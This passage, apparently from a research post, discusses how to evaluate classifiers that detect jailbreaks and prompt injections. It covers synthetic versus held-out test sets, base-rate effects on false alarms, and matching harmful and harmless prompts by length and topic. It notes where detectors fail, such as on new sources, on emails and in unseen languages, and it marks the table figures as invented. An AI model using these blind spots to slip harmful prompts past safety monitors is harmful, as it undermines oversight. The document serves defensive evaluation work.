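The ceiling also needs an adjustment when there are two kinds of error, since a model can reduce one by accepting more of the other. The tester should set the ceiling model's threshold so that both models have the same false-alarm rate. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Test | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts from familiar sources | 5% | 3% |
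| Rank-preserving rows | 18% | 6% |
| Ceiling model on those rows | 12% | 6% |
| Left-out source | 45% | 9% |

The synthetic test correctly indicates that both error rates may rise, but it greatly underestimates the missed harm. The ceiling model, which knows the synthetic distribution, still misses 12% of the harm in the synthetic rows, so only 6 points of the classifier's missed harm there are avoidable with that knowledge. Even those 6 points may come from labels that the generator changed.

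Error rates should be reported separately for harmful and harmless prompts because harmful prompts are usually rare in use. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe detected 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts from left-out datasets. If 1% of a million prompts were jailbreaks, the probe would catch 7,120 jailbreaks and raise 67,320 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged prompts would be a jailbreak. This problem would be easy to overlook with a test set that is half jailbreaks, or 97% jailbreaks.

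The comparison with a left-out source should cover several sources and several classifiers. With Fomin's 17 datasets, any two training sets share 15 of their 16 datasets, so the synthetic test would hardly change from one left-out source to the next, but accuracy on the real left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. A synthetic test that ranks classifiers in the right order would still be unlikely to predict which new source they will classify poorly.

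A synthetic test might still help to choose between classifiers, but even that is uncertain. A small neural network beat logistic regression on the same activations by 97.1% to 90.8% when AdvBench was left out, but lost by 45.8% to 71.4% when a set of email injections was left out. A synthetic test that ranked the two classifiers the same way both times would be wrong about one of these sources.

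### Matching texts across classes

Class-conditional generation preserves shortcuts based on a single feature. For example, if most harmful training prompts are long, a classifier can still use length to detect harmful prompts in the generated data. A text-level test can remove this shortcut by using real harmful and harmless prompts of similar length.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts are long, compared with 200 of 1,000 harmless ones. A classifier that uses only length is right 80% of the time, and it scores the same on a class-conditional test set that preserves each class's mix of lengths. If a tester keeps 200 long and 200 short prompts from each class, the classifier scores 50% on the resulting matched set of 800 real prompts.

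The tester can match topic and vocabulary in the same way. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program shares a verb with a threat to kill a person, but only the threat is harmful. People can read both and agree on the labels, which they cannot do with a synthetic embedding.

Fomin's tests of a language-model judge show why it is useful to take harmless test prompts from the same sources as the attacks. When prompted to act as a security analyst, the judge detected 93% of injections hidden in emails and other documents and raised false alarms on 18.9% of all harmless prompts. On harmless emails from one of the same collections as the injections, the false-alarm rate was 91.1%. The judge apparently reacted to the kind of document at least as much as to the hidden instruction, which was less obvious from the overall rate because other kinds of harmless prompts lowered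 it.

Matching on five length bands and 20 topics creates 100 groups, each of which needs prompts from both classes, and matching on vocabulary as well may leave almost no prompts. The tester can write new pairs by hand or with a language model, but if the model writes only one of the classes, its style may become another shortcut. Length also doesn't predict harm in a matched set, so a drop in accuracy on that set does not show how much accuracy the classifier would lose in traffic where length still predicts harm.

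The tester must also know which properties to match. If a test matches length and topic but every prompt is in English, it will not reveal that a classifier fails in a new language. To find that failure, the tester needs labelled prompts in the new language, both harmful and harmless.
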